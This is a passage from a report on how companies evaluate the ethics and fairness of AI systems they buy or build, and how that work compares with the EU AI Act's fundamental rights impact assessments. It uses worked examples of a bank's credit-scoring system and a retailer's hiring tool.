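| 30% | 15% | 15 points | 0.50 | 1.2 |

The lender in the first row passes the four-fifths rule even though it refuses people in group B four times as often. Approval rates are therefore worth reporting next to any ratio.

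Some measures compare the system's mistakes instead. "Equalised odds", for instance, would require the system to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and the same share of each group among people who wouldn't. This is closer to what many people mean by fairness, but the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can calculate the measure only by making assumptions about them.

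#### Closing the gap with software

Packages like AI Fairness 360 also contain methods for reducing a gap. One of them, reweighing, makes some training examples count for more than others. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is:

**Weight = (group's share of all people × outcome's share of all people) ÷ share of people with both**

Suppose the vendor had trained its system on past decisions with the same figures as the bank's test. Group B makes up 25% of applicants, lenders approved 56.25% of all applicants, and 11.25% of all applicants were approved members of group B. Each approved applicant from group B therefore gets a weight of 0.25 × 0.5625 ÷ 0.1125 = 1.25, and each approved applicant from group A gets about 0.94. Refused applicants get about 0.80 in group B and 1.09 in group A.

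With these weights, both groups have an approval rate of 56.25% in the training data, and the vendor retrains the model on the weighted data. The new model may still approve the groups at different rates because it can still use differences in income and debt.

The bank can't retrain a system it has bought, because it has neither the training data nor the right to do so. It could set a different cut-off score for each group without changing the model, but refusing someone a loan when the same score would have earned one in another group would probably be direct discrimination in the EU. European buyers can therefore use fairness software mainly to measure a problem and then raise it with the vendor.

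### Ethics audits

In an ethics audit, people outside the product team check a company's conduct or one of its systems against a set of principles. Companies rarely let researchers watch these audits, but the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, which published its own principles for data and AI in 2020, is an exception. AI governance researchers Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi observed it for twelve months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit.

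The main difficulties reported in AstraZeneca's AI ethics audit were applying common standards across a decentralised organisation, deciding what the audit should cover, getting employees to understand and accept changes, and measuring whether anything had improved. These problems had little to do with algorithms. One company's experience can't show how common they are, but none of them is specific to medicine.

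The bank would face the second difficulty immediately. Its credit-scoring system belongs in an audit, but the bank may also use a twelve-year-old spreadsheet to set overdraft limits, and someone must decide whether that counts as AI. The fourth difficulty is more serious, because an auditor could confirm that the bank has a fairness policy, trained staff and a committee that meets monthly, without learning whether fewer people in group B are being wrongly refused.

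The AstraZeneca audit was a single exercise, so there is no tool for anyone to maintain. Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues described in 2021, is a repeatable process for examining one system in its setting. It has three phases:

1. **Set up:** the assessors check for conflicts of interest and agree with the system's owner on scope and access.
2. **Assess:** specialists from several fields work through realistic scenarios, examine the evidence and describe the ethical problems they see. They then match those problems to the expert group's seven requirements.
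3. **Resolve:** they discuss conflicts between values and recommend what the owner should do.

One early assessment examined a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Among other things, the assessors considered whether it would work as well for callers who weren't fluent in Danish, and whether dispatchers would act on an alert without an explanation.

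The second phase is cleverly ordered, because the assessors discuss specific cases before turning to headings such as "fairness". Suppose the bank's assessors discuss a nurse who moved to the country eight months ago and has a steady salary but no local borrowing record. The data scientist sees missing data, the lawyer sees possible indirect discrimination, and a debt adviser knows that the nurse will probably go to a much more expensive lender. If the team had started from the heading "fairness", it might have written down only the lawyer's point.

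The owner receives findings and recommendations, and usually decides alone whether to follow them. The process is also hard to repeat cheaply because the quality of the result depends on which specialists take part. The network behind Z-Inspection was still active in 2025.

### Management standards

A management standard covers how an organisation runs all its AI work. The main international one is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which applies to companies that use AI as well as those that make it. The company must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An independent certification body can then check these arrangements and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

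Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes the company as one of the few with certification across a broad portfolio, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Certification is one of the few methods in this section in which an outsider can withhold approval. But the certifier approves the management system, not the fairness of a particular product. The bank's vendor could hold a valid certificate and still sell a scoring system with an unexplained 5-point gap if it had followed its procedures for assessing and accepting the risk.

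ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is more specific. It gives guidance on when to assess how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society, whom to involve, what to record and how to connect the assessment with the company's other risk work. Companies can't get a certificate for following it. It is probably better than ISO/IEC 42001 for a bank that wants help writing an assessment, while ISO/IEC 42001 is better for a bank that writes good assessments but doesn't follow up on them.

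The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its free AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions with 19 categories beneath them. For the bank, they might work like this:

- **Govern:** the board makes the head of lending responsible for the scoring system.
- **Map:** her team works out who applies, who else the decisions affect and what could go wrong.
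- **Measure:** analysts calculate approval ratios every month, with and without adjustments.
- **Manage:** she decides whether the gap justifies manual review and finds the money for it.

Under NIST's framework, each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, and nobody issues an official certificate. The framework is useful mostly because it connects the steps, so an analyst who finds a gap knows whom to tell, and that person has a budget. It remains in use, and Microsoft still organised its risk management around the four functions in 2026.

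### Evaluating a system the buyer can't see inside

The bank and the retailer have no access to the code or the training data of the systems they buy. That rules out less than one might expect:

| Method | What the buyer needs from the vendor | Suitability for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Answers about data and testing | Good for finding questions to ask |
| Impact assessment | Intended uses and known limitations | Good, because much of it concerns the buyer's own use |
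| Approval ratio | Scores or decisions | Good, if the buyer knows people's groups |
| Reweighing | Training data and the right to retrain | Poor; a job for the vendor |
| Ethics audit | Access under the contract | Good for high stakes, but expensive |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate and its scope | Useful for choosing a vendor |
| NIST framework | Very little | Good for organising the buyer's own work |

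The bank would naturally start with the approval ratio. The retailer will find this ratio harder to use because it may not know its applicants' ethnic origin and often has no good reason to ask. It can instead use paired tests, which don't require collecting sensitive data about anyone. Its staff could take 200 realistic applications, make a copy of each that differs only in the applicant's name or in a career break, and run both versions through the ranking tool. If the copies with career breaks consistently rank lower, the retailer can raise this with the vendor.

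Paired tests reveal only the effects somebody thought to test for, and they miss problems that depend on many small differences between real applicants. But they are cheap, need no access to the model, and produce results a personnel department can understand.

All of this is easier to arrange before the purchase. A vendor has much more reason to supply test results by group, show the scope of its certificate and permit paired tests while it is trying to win the contract than after the retailer has signed for three years.

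## Where does voluntary ethics evaluation fall short?

Critics of voluntary evaluation often combine three complaints that need different remedies: that companies don't evaluate their AI, that they do it badly, and that they do it and then ignore the results. If the retailer never tests its ranking tool, a duty to test would help. If it tests for the wrong things, it needs better methods or better-trained staff. But if it learns that the tool marks down people with career breaks and keeps using it anyway, another test would only add paperwork.

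The evidence is strongest for the second complaint, that companies concentrate on privacy and, increasingly, bias, and tend to overlook other harms. The evidence is also fairly good that few companies assess effects on people's rights in a structured way, although nobody has a reliable figure. A few cases and some plausible motives support the third complaint, but none of the studies below traces a set of evaluations to the decisions that followed.

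### How many companies evaluate their AI?

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the largest count, covering 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Most are large because the researchers ranked companies in each sector by market value and number of employees. A language model read each company's public documents, such as annual reports and privacy policies, and recorded a practice only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

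| What companies report | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,300 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,190 |
| At least one kind of impact assessment for AI | 28% | 830 |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | 18% | 535 |
| Environmental impact assessment | 11% | 325 |
| Controls to reduce bias | 9% | 265 |
| Human rights impact assessment | 7% | 210 |
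| Ethical impact assessment | 5% | 150 |
| An external AI ethics advisory board | 0.8% | 25 |

Of the companies with bias controls, 2% mentioned an audit by a third party. That is about five companies in the whole sample.

A company that discloses no evaluation may still have done one. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO acknowledge that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction". However, in an article about the report, Thomson Reuters describes the 72% of companies that reported no impact assessment as conducting none. The bank could easily be among that 72% even if it wrote an excellent FRIA, since few banks would want to disclose that their software refuses 500 people a year for no good reason.

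The DPIA figure suggests that a lot of assessment goes unreported. Companies from Europe and the UK, where a DPIA is often compulsory, make up 27% of the sample. If all of them had reported one for an AI system, the figure for the whole sample would be at least 27%, but it is 18%. Some of these companies may have had no high-risk processing, and some may have broken the law, but a good many probably did a DPIA and didn't report it.

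The figures, including the 5%, could also be too high, because a company may report a single meeting as an "ethical impact assessment".

The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. If companies disclose all types of assessment at about the same rate, DPIAs are more than three times as common as ethical assessments. That assumption could be wrong, but it is hard to say in which direction, because companies have reason to publicize ethical assessments with good results and hide those with bad ones.

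### What people in these companies say

Researchers can get around the disclosure problem by interviewing people. For FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers held 38 interviews about AI in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. They spoke to outside experts and to providers and deployers of systems likely to count as high-risk. The systems concerned asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

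None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also investigated bias.

The sample is small and leaves out credit scoring. Still, if a fifth of such organisations did structured assessments, a random group of 20 would contain none only about 1% of the time. FRA's interviewees weren't a random group, and some of them worked with the same system, so this is only a rough guide. But it is hard to believe that the practice was common and the researchers just happened to miss it. (The FRIA duty didn't apply yet, so the organisations weren't breaking it, and some may have started since.)

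Voluntary ethics evaluation can fall short when it isn't structured. One provider of an AI system for employment held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data. It considered these meetings risk management, although it had never called them that. They may well have improved the product, but an outsider can't check them, and they could easily stop if the person who cared about them left.

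Another provider told FRA that it hadn't developed internal guidelines because its customers hadn't shown enough interest in fundamental rights. If that is typical, a bank or retailer that asks a vendor for test results broken down by group may also improve the vendor's work for its other customers.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. All worked in organisations where AI was already part of core business processes. The study lists who raised each problem:

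- 13 described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering or reducing the risks;
- 10 said they had to have blind faith that outside suppliers complied with the rules;
- 10 wanted clearer lines of responsibility;
- 8 mentioned a lack of tools for assessing AI;
- 6 mentioned a lack of systematic bias testing;
- 6 said they lacked the time or resources to test for bias and reduce it.

The other nine people may also have lacked systematic bias testing but not mentioned it. The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional networks. The group included people in marketing and customer support but no machine learning engineers, who might have known about tests their colleagues hadn't heard of.

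The OECD's catalogue already listed 938 tools in 2025, so the most likely reason people complain about missing tools is that they can't find one that fits their system or don't have the time to adapt one. Taking a supplier's compliance on trust is the more worrying problem for the bank and the retailer, because it leaves a buyer with no evaluation of its own if the supplier's was poor.

*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, early 2026) is a survey of readiness for the AI Act. It draws on interviews with ten experts, mostly based in Germany, followed by an online questionnaire with 15 responses. Participants considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no structured way to identify its obligations, pass rule changes on to project teams, or keep evidence of compliance.

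With 15 respondents, each person counts for almost 7 percentage points. If ten of them had said their organisation lacked such a process, the true share could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%, even if the sample had been random. The researchers recruited people through social media, mailing lists and direct contact, so the sample wasn't random. They were also exploring an AI tool for checking project requirements against the Act, which gave them some reason to look for a gap the tool could fill.

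The survey is weak evidence about ethics evaluation, because a company's knowledge of its legal obligations, such as those in Article 26, doesn't show whether it has a good ethics review or cares whom its system harms.

### What the evaluations leave out

Organisations that evaluate their AI tend to check for only a few harms. None of the people FRA interviewed about employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, and none of those interviewed about education mentioned the right to education. A retailer that doesn't consider that its hiring tool can deny people access to work may test the tool's accuracy but never ask how a wrongly rejected applicant could have the decision reviewed.

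Some organisations had trouble even with the most obvious right. A company developing software that detects asylum seekers' dialects said it saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later indicated that the software's results might influence the asylum decision. An expert explained that if the software misjudges the dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying about where they come from.

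A reassuring result can also be hard to interpret. One organisation that used a system to assess risks in prisoners' behaviour reported that two audits had found no bias related to the system's variables. That finding doesn't show whether the system's results are fair to different groups. The bank's system might pass a similar check even though its weighting of borrowing records puts group B at a disadvantage.

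Providers and deployers were more aware of discrimination than those in a similar FRA study in 2020, but FRA found that this awareness doesn't necessarily lead to better assessments.

#### Uneven tools

The supply of tools is also uneven. In the OECD's catalogue, Papademas and colleagues found more tools for transparency than for any other goal, followed by fairness and robustness, and far fewer for explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability. Transparency mostly means making information available, while explainability means that a person can understand a decision. The bank could have a detailed model card from its vendor and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused her loan.

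Courses, guides and other educational tools were the rarest type in the catalogue. This shortage was already apparent in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, where Tidjon and Khomh (2022) examined 121 attempts to put AI principles into practice, including laws, standards and checklists. They counted 28 pieces of software and only 10 training courses.

The catalogue also contains 24 trust marks, schemes that certify or label AI as trustworthy. They focus mainly on testing finished systems and monitoring them in use, and few cover planning a system or collecting the data for it. Papademas and colleagues compared only the trust marks this way, so the comparison doesn't show that the other 914 tools also cover little of early design.

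Problems found late are more expensive to fix. The bank's vendor decided how to use borrowing records when it designed and trained its system. An assessor who had asked about recent immigrants at that stage might have changed the design in an afternoon. Once the bank finds the gap, the vendor has to retrain a product it has already sold to other lenders.

Counts like these measure only which tools exist, not which ones people use or need. One good tool for measuring energy use could serve as many companies as fifty competing tools for measuring bias. The researchers also relied on the OECD's labels without checking them.

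#### Who is supposed to use them

An older study, *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023), analysed in depth 27 of the 57 candidate AI ethics toolkits found in a 2021 search. The toolkits often called for a wide range of people to take part, including people without technical backgrounds, but they largely supported technical work by individual practitioners. With few exceptions, they gave no advice on how to involve anyone else or how to deal with power within a company.

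That second omission matters if a data scientist at the bank finds the gap between groups A and B. Fairness software will calculate the gap precisely, but it won't help her persuade a head of lending whose bonus depends on approving loans quickly and cheaply.

Wong and colleagues chose the 27 toolkits for variety, not as a representative sample, and read them without watching anyone use them. Their study is also partly out of date. Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 have since become available, and a company that follows one at least has someone to whom a data scientist can report results, though the study's criticism still applies to most fairness software.

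#### Auditing and the people affected

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) found a comparable imbalance in auditing. They classified 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, mostly in North America. Many tools were for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer were for discovering harms (45 of the 390), communicating audit results or pressing for change. Auditors often adapted existing tools or built their own. In an earlier survey of 152 auditors that the study cites, 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

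The category with 45 tools includes hotlines, reporting forms and public databases of incidents, which are some of the main ways affected people can tell an auditor that something has gone wrong. If twenty rejected applicants compared their experiences, they might notice a problem that the retailer's paired tests had missed, such as the tool ranking people lower when their qualifications come from abroad.

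Ojewale and colleagues stopped collecting tools in September 2023, and some things have improved since. Auditors have less need to invent a framework now that there are newer ISO standards. The AI Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. According to FRA, these bodies can also have a high-risk system tested in certain situations. Voluntary auditors often lack this kind of access.

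The people affected have gained less, because companies can still choose whether to consult them.

### What AI developers publish about their models

Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They are relevant to the retailer if it connects a chatbot to its applications inbox, but less so to the bank, whose scoring system is probably much narrower. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish about these models' social impacts. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders.

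The researchers scored seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Each source got a score from 0 to 3 on each topic: 0 for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results without enough context, and 3 for an evaluation that readers could properly understand.

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers looked for sources. A developer gets a zero for every topic its report leaves out, but the researchers searched for outside studies topic by topic, so a study that ignored privacy wouldn't normally turn up among the privacy studies. The developers' average is poor even without the comparison, because a developer would score higher by mentioning every topic vaguely.

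Outsiders can't fill all the gaps. They can test a model for bias by using it, but its answers don't show how much electricity its training used or what the people who labelled its data were paid. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered data and moderation work at all.

Environmental reporting has also got worse. Developers' reports averaged 2.25 across four models in the third quarter of 2022, but 0.18 across 11 models three years later. Developers once published environmental figures, so a lack of methods can't fully explain the decline. The trend for bias reporting is less clear. Reuel and colleagues also found a decline, but the quarterly average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 at the very end of the period.

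The researchers also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers, and some of their answers support the point about undisclosed evaluation. One said that companies don't report on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Another said that developers consider bias to a reasonable extent, but that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". A company with a low score for bias may therefore have done some testing that it chose not to mention.

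The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how widely developers think this way, but this attitude would explain the pattern in the scores, where offensive content, which can embarrass a company's business customers, was on average the most consistently reported topic.

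The scores measure how fully someone described an evaluation, not how good it was, so a developer could get a 3 for thoroughly describing a bad test. The retailer would learn little about how the chatbot ranks CVs even from a good test of the model, because nobody designed the test for that use.

### Do the results change anything?

FRA reports that an organisation using AI in employment had measured bias by gender and age. The person interviewed said that this had raised awareness but "unfortunately" hadn't led to any new processes, measures or policies. FRA doesn't report what the tests found. If they showed no serious bias, there was little to change, although the word "unfortunately" suggests that the speaker thought changes were needed.

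A more common outcome may be a response that doesn't fit the problem. The measures organisations described to FRA relied heavily on human oversight and didn't systematically address the risks those organisations had identified. Suppose the retailer learns that its tool marks down people with career breaks, and responds by reminding recruiters that they may overrule the ranking. It can record that it acted on the finding, but a recruiter with 300 applications to get through will probably still start at the top of the list.

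A company might ignore a result for financial reasons. Of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed, six described a conflict between fairness and profit, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance. To respond properly, the bank would have to pay for about 1,300 hours of manual review a year. If it does nothing, most of the harm falls on applicants it has refused.

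The existence of these motives doesn't show how often companies act on them. To show that a company ignored an evaluation, a researcher has to see the findings, the decision and what happened to the system afterwards. Companies are least likely to share embarrassing findings, so the small number of known cases is poor evidence that the problem is rare, just as silence about assessments is poor evidence that nobody does them.

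Counting the changes companies make after ethics reviews wouldn't show how well voluntary evaluation works. A company that changes ten of the 100 systems it reviews is doing well if reviewers found serious problems in 12, but it ignored most of what it learned if they found problems in 60. The count would also miss problems that designers may fix in advance because they know a review is coming. A useful study would need access to the findings of every review, including those that a company would rather not discuss.

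### Is it ethics washing?

McCormack and colleagues note that voluntary measures typically had little outside validation and drew accusations of ethics washing, which means using talk about ethics to avoid change or regulation. Ojewale and colleagues mention a related problem, "audit washing", in which a company's internal audit gives false assurance.

Four in ten large companies tell the public that a board or committee oversees their AI, and fewer than one in ten report any controls on bias. These disclosure figures seem to fit the charge, but they could also reflect companies that set up a committee last year and haven't got any further, or that have bias controls and don't publish them.

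The strong form of the accusation is about motive, and none of these studies is designed to test it. They also don't examine lobbying, so they can't show whether companies use their ethics programmes to argue against regulation.

Some of the evidence points the other way. The developer who downplays bias was describing roughly the reverse of ethics washing, a company that does more than it cares to admit. And an expert who helps organisations assess their AI told FRA that many clients ask for a check on fundamental rights even when their system isn't high-risk and the Act doesn't require one. (Clients of such a firm are presumably keener than most companies.)

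A weaker form of the charge doesn't require bad intentions and is easier to support. An evaluation misleads people if they rely on it more than it deserves. The bank may skip its own tests because its vendor has an ethics committee. The vendor may sincerely believe in that committee, but good intentions on both sides don't help the 500 people who are refused loans.

The bank could test for this before signing the contract by asking the vendor for one example of an evaluation that led it to change or withdraw a product, with the test results from before and after. A vendor with no example may have built good products from the start, but the bank would have no evidence that the vendor's evaluations work and should budget for its own.

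## How much of an ethics evaluation counts towards the Act's requirements?

No voluntary evaluation, including ALTAI or an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment, can replace a legal duty under the AI Act. But a company that has done one properly already has much of what a FRIA must contain, especially descriptions of what the system does, whom it affects and who oversees it. It usually has less of the evidence it needs. It may also have information the law doesn't require, such as how much energy the system uses or whether the company needed it.

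### Item by item

The questions in this table are paraphrases, because toolkits word them differently. The articles cited are from the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke. A "FRIA deployer" is a deployer that Article 27 covers, such as the bank but not the retailer.

| Subject | Typical toolkit question | Article | Who owes the duty | Toolkit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and justification | What is the system for, and why use AI? | 27(1)(a) and (b) | FRIA deployers | Reuse the purpose; the justification isn't used |
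| Affected groups | Who could benefit or suffer? | 27(1)(c) | FRIA deployers | Extend to the people in this particular use |
| Data and bias | Is the data representative, and does someone test for bias? | 10; 26(4); 27(1)(d) | Provider for training data; every deployer for input data it controls; FRIA deployers for risks | Extend with test results |
| Transparency | Do people know AI is involved, and can the company explain results? | 13; 26(11); 86 | Provider towards deployers; every deployer towards the people affected | Extend |
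| Human oversight | Can someone overrule the system? | 14; 26(2); 27(1)(e) | Provider for the design; every deployer for its staff; FRIA deployers for a description | Extend with training and working time |
| Complaints | Can people challenge a result? | 27(1)(f) | FRIA deployers | Reuse, if a real procedure exists |
| Monitoring | Does anyone check the system after launch? | 72; 26(5) | Provider; every deployer | Extend with triggers for action |
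| Environment | How much energy does the system use? | 95(2), voluntary | Nobody | Not used |
| Effects on society | Could it harm jobs, communities or democracy? | 27(1)(d), in part | FRIA deployers, where it harms groups they have identified | Mostly not used |

Only half of a typical answer about purpose is useful for the FRIA. The bank must describe how it will use the system, but Article 27 doesn't require it to explain why it wants the system or what else it considered. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits for individuals, groups and society, among other criteria, when deciding whether to add a category of use to the high-risk list, but no deployer has to show that its own system is worth having. The bank's justification is still worth keeping, because if the system puts group B at a disadvantage, a court may ask what legitimate aim the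 bank had and whether it could have achieved that aim with less harm.

Lists of affected groups usually need more detail. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine the FRIA in terms of intersectionality, the way several characteristics combine to put someone at a disadvantage. Suppose half the bank's applicants in each group are women. In group A the system approves 60% of both sexes, but in group B it approves 52% of the men and 38% of the women. Across both groups, it approves 54.5% of women and 58% of men. A bank that checked sex and ethnic origin separately would find a gap of 3.5 percentage points between the sexes and 15 between the groups, but would miss the 38% approval rate for women in group B.

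An ethics evaluation's answers about transparency tend to be too general to meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a deployer's decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that rely on almost any Annex III system, so the retailer's rejected applicants have it unless other EU law already gives them the same right. A company that ticked "yes, we can explain our results" still has to write an explanation that an applicant would understand.

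Environmental protection is one of the Act's stated aims, and a deployer must report serious environmental harm as a serious incident. But Article 9 limits the provider's risk management to health, safety and fundamental rights, and only the voluntary codes in Article 95 cover assessing a system's environmental impact. The vendor's instructions must specify the computing resources the system needs, and the bank can reuse that information in its ethics evaluation to help estimate energy use.

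It is less clear whether assessing effects on society counts towards the Act's requirements. Article 27 concerns harm to the groups that the deployer has identified, so it fits harm to loan applicants better than harm spread thinly over a whole town. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wanted official guidance to recommend that FRIAs address collective and societal harms, which suggests that Article 27 does not clearly require this.

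### What the bank can carry into its FRIA

Suppose the bank completed ALTAI in early 2027, while it was choosing a vendor. That autumn it wrote an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment covering all its consumer lending. It now has to write the FRIA for the credit-scoring system it will start using in March 2028.

| FRIA element | What the bank already has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | A description of consumer lending | How the cut-off score works for this loan |
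| (b) Period and frequency | Nothing | One sentence |
| (c) People affected | Applicants and loan officers | Guarantors, and people with short local borrowing records |
| (d) Specific risks | A list of possible harms, and a "yes" to bias testing | The vendor's instructions, test results for the bank's own applicants, and an examination of each right |
| (e) Human oversight | A statement that officers can overrule the score | A match with the vendor's instructions, and staff time |
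| (f) If harm occurs | The general complaints procedure | When to suspend the system, and what to do for people already refused |

The bank would save perhaps a week or two of writing. It would save much less on element (d), because it filled in ALTAI before it had the vendor's instructions and before it had tested the system on its own applicants. Element (e) is also less complete than it looks, because FRA warned in 2025 that human oversight is no blanket solution, and the bank hasn't yet budgeted for the officers' time.

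The bank must also check whether its old ALTAI answers are still true. If the vendor released a new version over the summer, an answer about accuracy may describe software the bank will never use.

Article 27 also poses a formal obstacle because it lets a deployer cross-reference its DPIA but has no similar rule for ethics evaluations. The bank should therefore copy the relevant text from its ISO/IEC 42005 assessment into the official template instead of attaching the assessment. But the article also lets a deployer rely on "existing impact assessments carried out by provider" without limiting the kind of assessment. So although the bank knows far more about its applicants, the vendor's ISO/IEC 42005 assessment might count where the bank's own would not, which legislators probably didn't intend.

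Some of the bank's material does not belong in the FRIA. For example, the ISO/IEC 42005 assessment might record that customers will get a decision in ten minutes instead of three days, that the system will use little electricity, and that junior loan officers will have fewer chances to learn the job. The bank should keep these findings with its other records and make someone responsible for acting on the last one.

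The bank Intesa Sanpaolo worked with researchers from two universities to build its own fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) method, and applied it to a lending system called LoanLens. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues describe how the method, FRIAct, combines a questionnaire with a risk matrix. MediaLaws' *Questions proposal* (2025) sets out guiding questions for such a matrix, covering the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights one at a time, starting with human dignity. The questions are based on the Charter's text, legal commentaries and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

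A bank that starts from an ethics toolkit would work in the opposite order, from headings such as "fairness" to the rights they bring to mind. The Intesa Sanpaolo approach is more likely to turn up a right that nobody had thought of, though this is only a plausible guess. Seven of the ten authors work for Intesa Sanpaolo, and they didn't set out to compare their method with an adapted ethics questionnaire. The approach also needs lawyers, and Intesa Sanpaolo had help that a small lender could not easily get.

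### Differences that the table hides

An ethics evaluation and a FRIA can cover the same question but apply different standards. An ethics evaluation measures a system against values that the company or the toolkit's designers chose. McCormack and Bendechache, whose review drew its main findings from 34 papers, found that evaluation criteria were inconsistent even between similar industries that used similar methods. One bank can define fairness as equal approval rates and another as equal error rates, and both can pass. In a FRIA, a bank has to use the rights in the Charter, including any on which its product performs badly.

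An ethics evaluation also often differs from the Act's assessments in what it covers. A conformity assessment covers a product, a FRIA covers one deployer's use of it, and an ethics evaluation can cover either. At the bank, 40% of group B and 10% of group A have short borrowing records, and that 30-point difference produces most of the unexplained 5-point gap in approvals. Suppose it produces the whole gap, and that at another lender 16% of group B and 10% of group A have short records. With a difference of only 6 points, the same software would produce a gap of about 1 point there. The vendor could test its product on that lender's applicants and truthfully report a small gap, but the bank would be wrong to copy the result into its FRIA.

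After any assessment, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a voluntary evaluation, a manager usually decides. In a conformity assessment by internal control, the provider decides, and after a FRIA the bank accepts the risk simply by using the system. The people who may be refused a loan have no vote in any of these procedures.

A company can keep an ethics evaluation to itself, but the bank's FRIA results go to the market surveillance authority, and an equality body can obtain them there if it needs them for its work. Applicants don't automatically get to see them, and the authorities have to protect trade secrets. Equality bodies have the power to obtain documents that companies create or keep under the Act. That may not include an ethics evaluation that the retailer wrote voluntarily, though other laws might give them access to it.

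The company decides how to respond to a bad result in an ethics evaluation. A bad FRIA doesn't stop the bank from using the system either, but it can trigger other duties. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers people's rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must order corrective action, withdrawal or recall, normally within 15 working days. The bank's finding about group B could therefore lead the authority to make the vendor change the product for all its customers, whereas an ethics evaluation would lead to such a change only if the vendor agreed.

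### Are rights a better test than ethics?

Mantelero argued in 2024 that fundamental rights are a firmer basis for assessment than vaguely defined ethical principles. ENNHRI similarly wanted the methods and benchmarks for FRIAs to rest on human rights standards. If a company discriminates against a job applicant, she has a legal claim, courts have decided similar cases, and a judge can order compensation, whereas if it only breaks a promise of "fairness", all she can do is complain. The company also can't change the legal definition of discrimination to suit its test results.

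This point has some merit even when nobody sues. McCormack and Bendechache note that experts in AI or law often disagree with laypeople about what is fair. A legal right provides a way to settle that disagreement, though it doesn't remove it.

But rights are less firm than this suggests. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states. Against a private company, people usually have to rely on more specific laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, although the Court of Justice has applied some Charter rights directly between private parties. An entry under "human dignity" in the bank's FRIA may therefore give a refused applicant a much weaker basis for a court claim than one under "non-discrimination". People can also disagree almost as much about whether a limit on a right is proportionate as about what is fair.

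A rights test can also miss people. In the calculation above, about one in six people with short borrowing records are refused a loan because the system gives weight to long ones. In group A, this affects 500 of 3,000 people. In group B, it affects about 670 of 4,000, of whom 500 are the excess that the bank counted as unexplained refusals. The reason is equally poor in both groups, since the bank found little evidence that short records predict default. But the 500 people in group A don't belong to the disadvantaged group, so the case for indirect discrimination doesn't cover them. The bank might notice them under consumer protection, where there is no equally clear test. An ethics evaluation that considered whether the rule treats people fairly would find all of them.

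#### Questions to which the Act requires no answer

Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, describes the law as a compromise. He discusses legislators' decision to move away from a broader approach that centred on whether society finds an AI system acceptable. Masai, Carta and Arnaldi, in *Governing AI Through Assessment*, criticise the FRIA from the perspective of technology assessment, a field that studies the wider consequences of new technologies, often to advise parliaments. Questions from this broader tradition include:

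- Should the company use AI for this decision at all, or would a simpler method do?
- Is it fair to judge people by something they can't easily change, if it predicts well and the law allows it?
- Who gets the benefit, and are they the same people who bear the risk?
- What happens to the skills of loan officers or recruiters who mostly confirm a score?
- Is the result worth the energy that it takes?

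For the banned practices, legislators have answered the first question themselves. For every other use, the Act leaves it to the company.

People who favour a rights test can reply that it sometimes addresses the first question too. If a system interferes with someone's right, the company has to consider whether it could achieve the same aim in a less harmful way, which may mean doing without the system. Under the guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, a FRIA must inform the decision to deploy. ENNHRI wanted guidance to stress that a FRIA's main purpose is to prevent violations. On this view, a FRIA comes too late if it starts after the bank has signed the contract.

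Both sides would let an assessment end in a decision not to use the system, so they disagree less than it first appears. They differ mainly over cases where no right is clearly at stake or where the harm is lawful. A FRIA gives a company little help with those cases. An ethics evaluation may give it a good answer, but no one is required to follow it.

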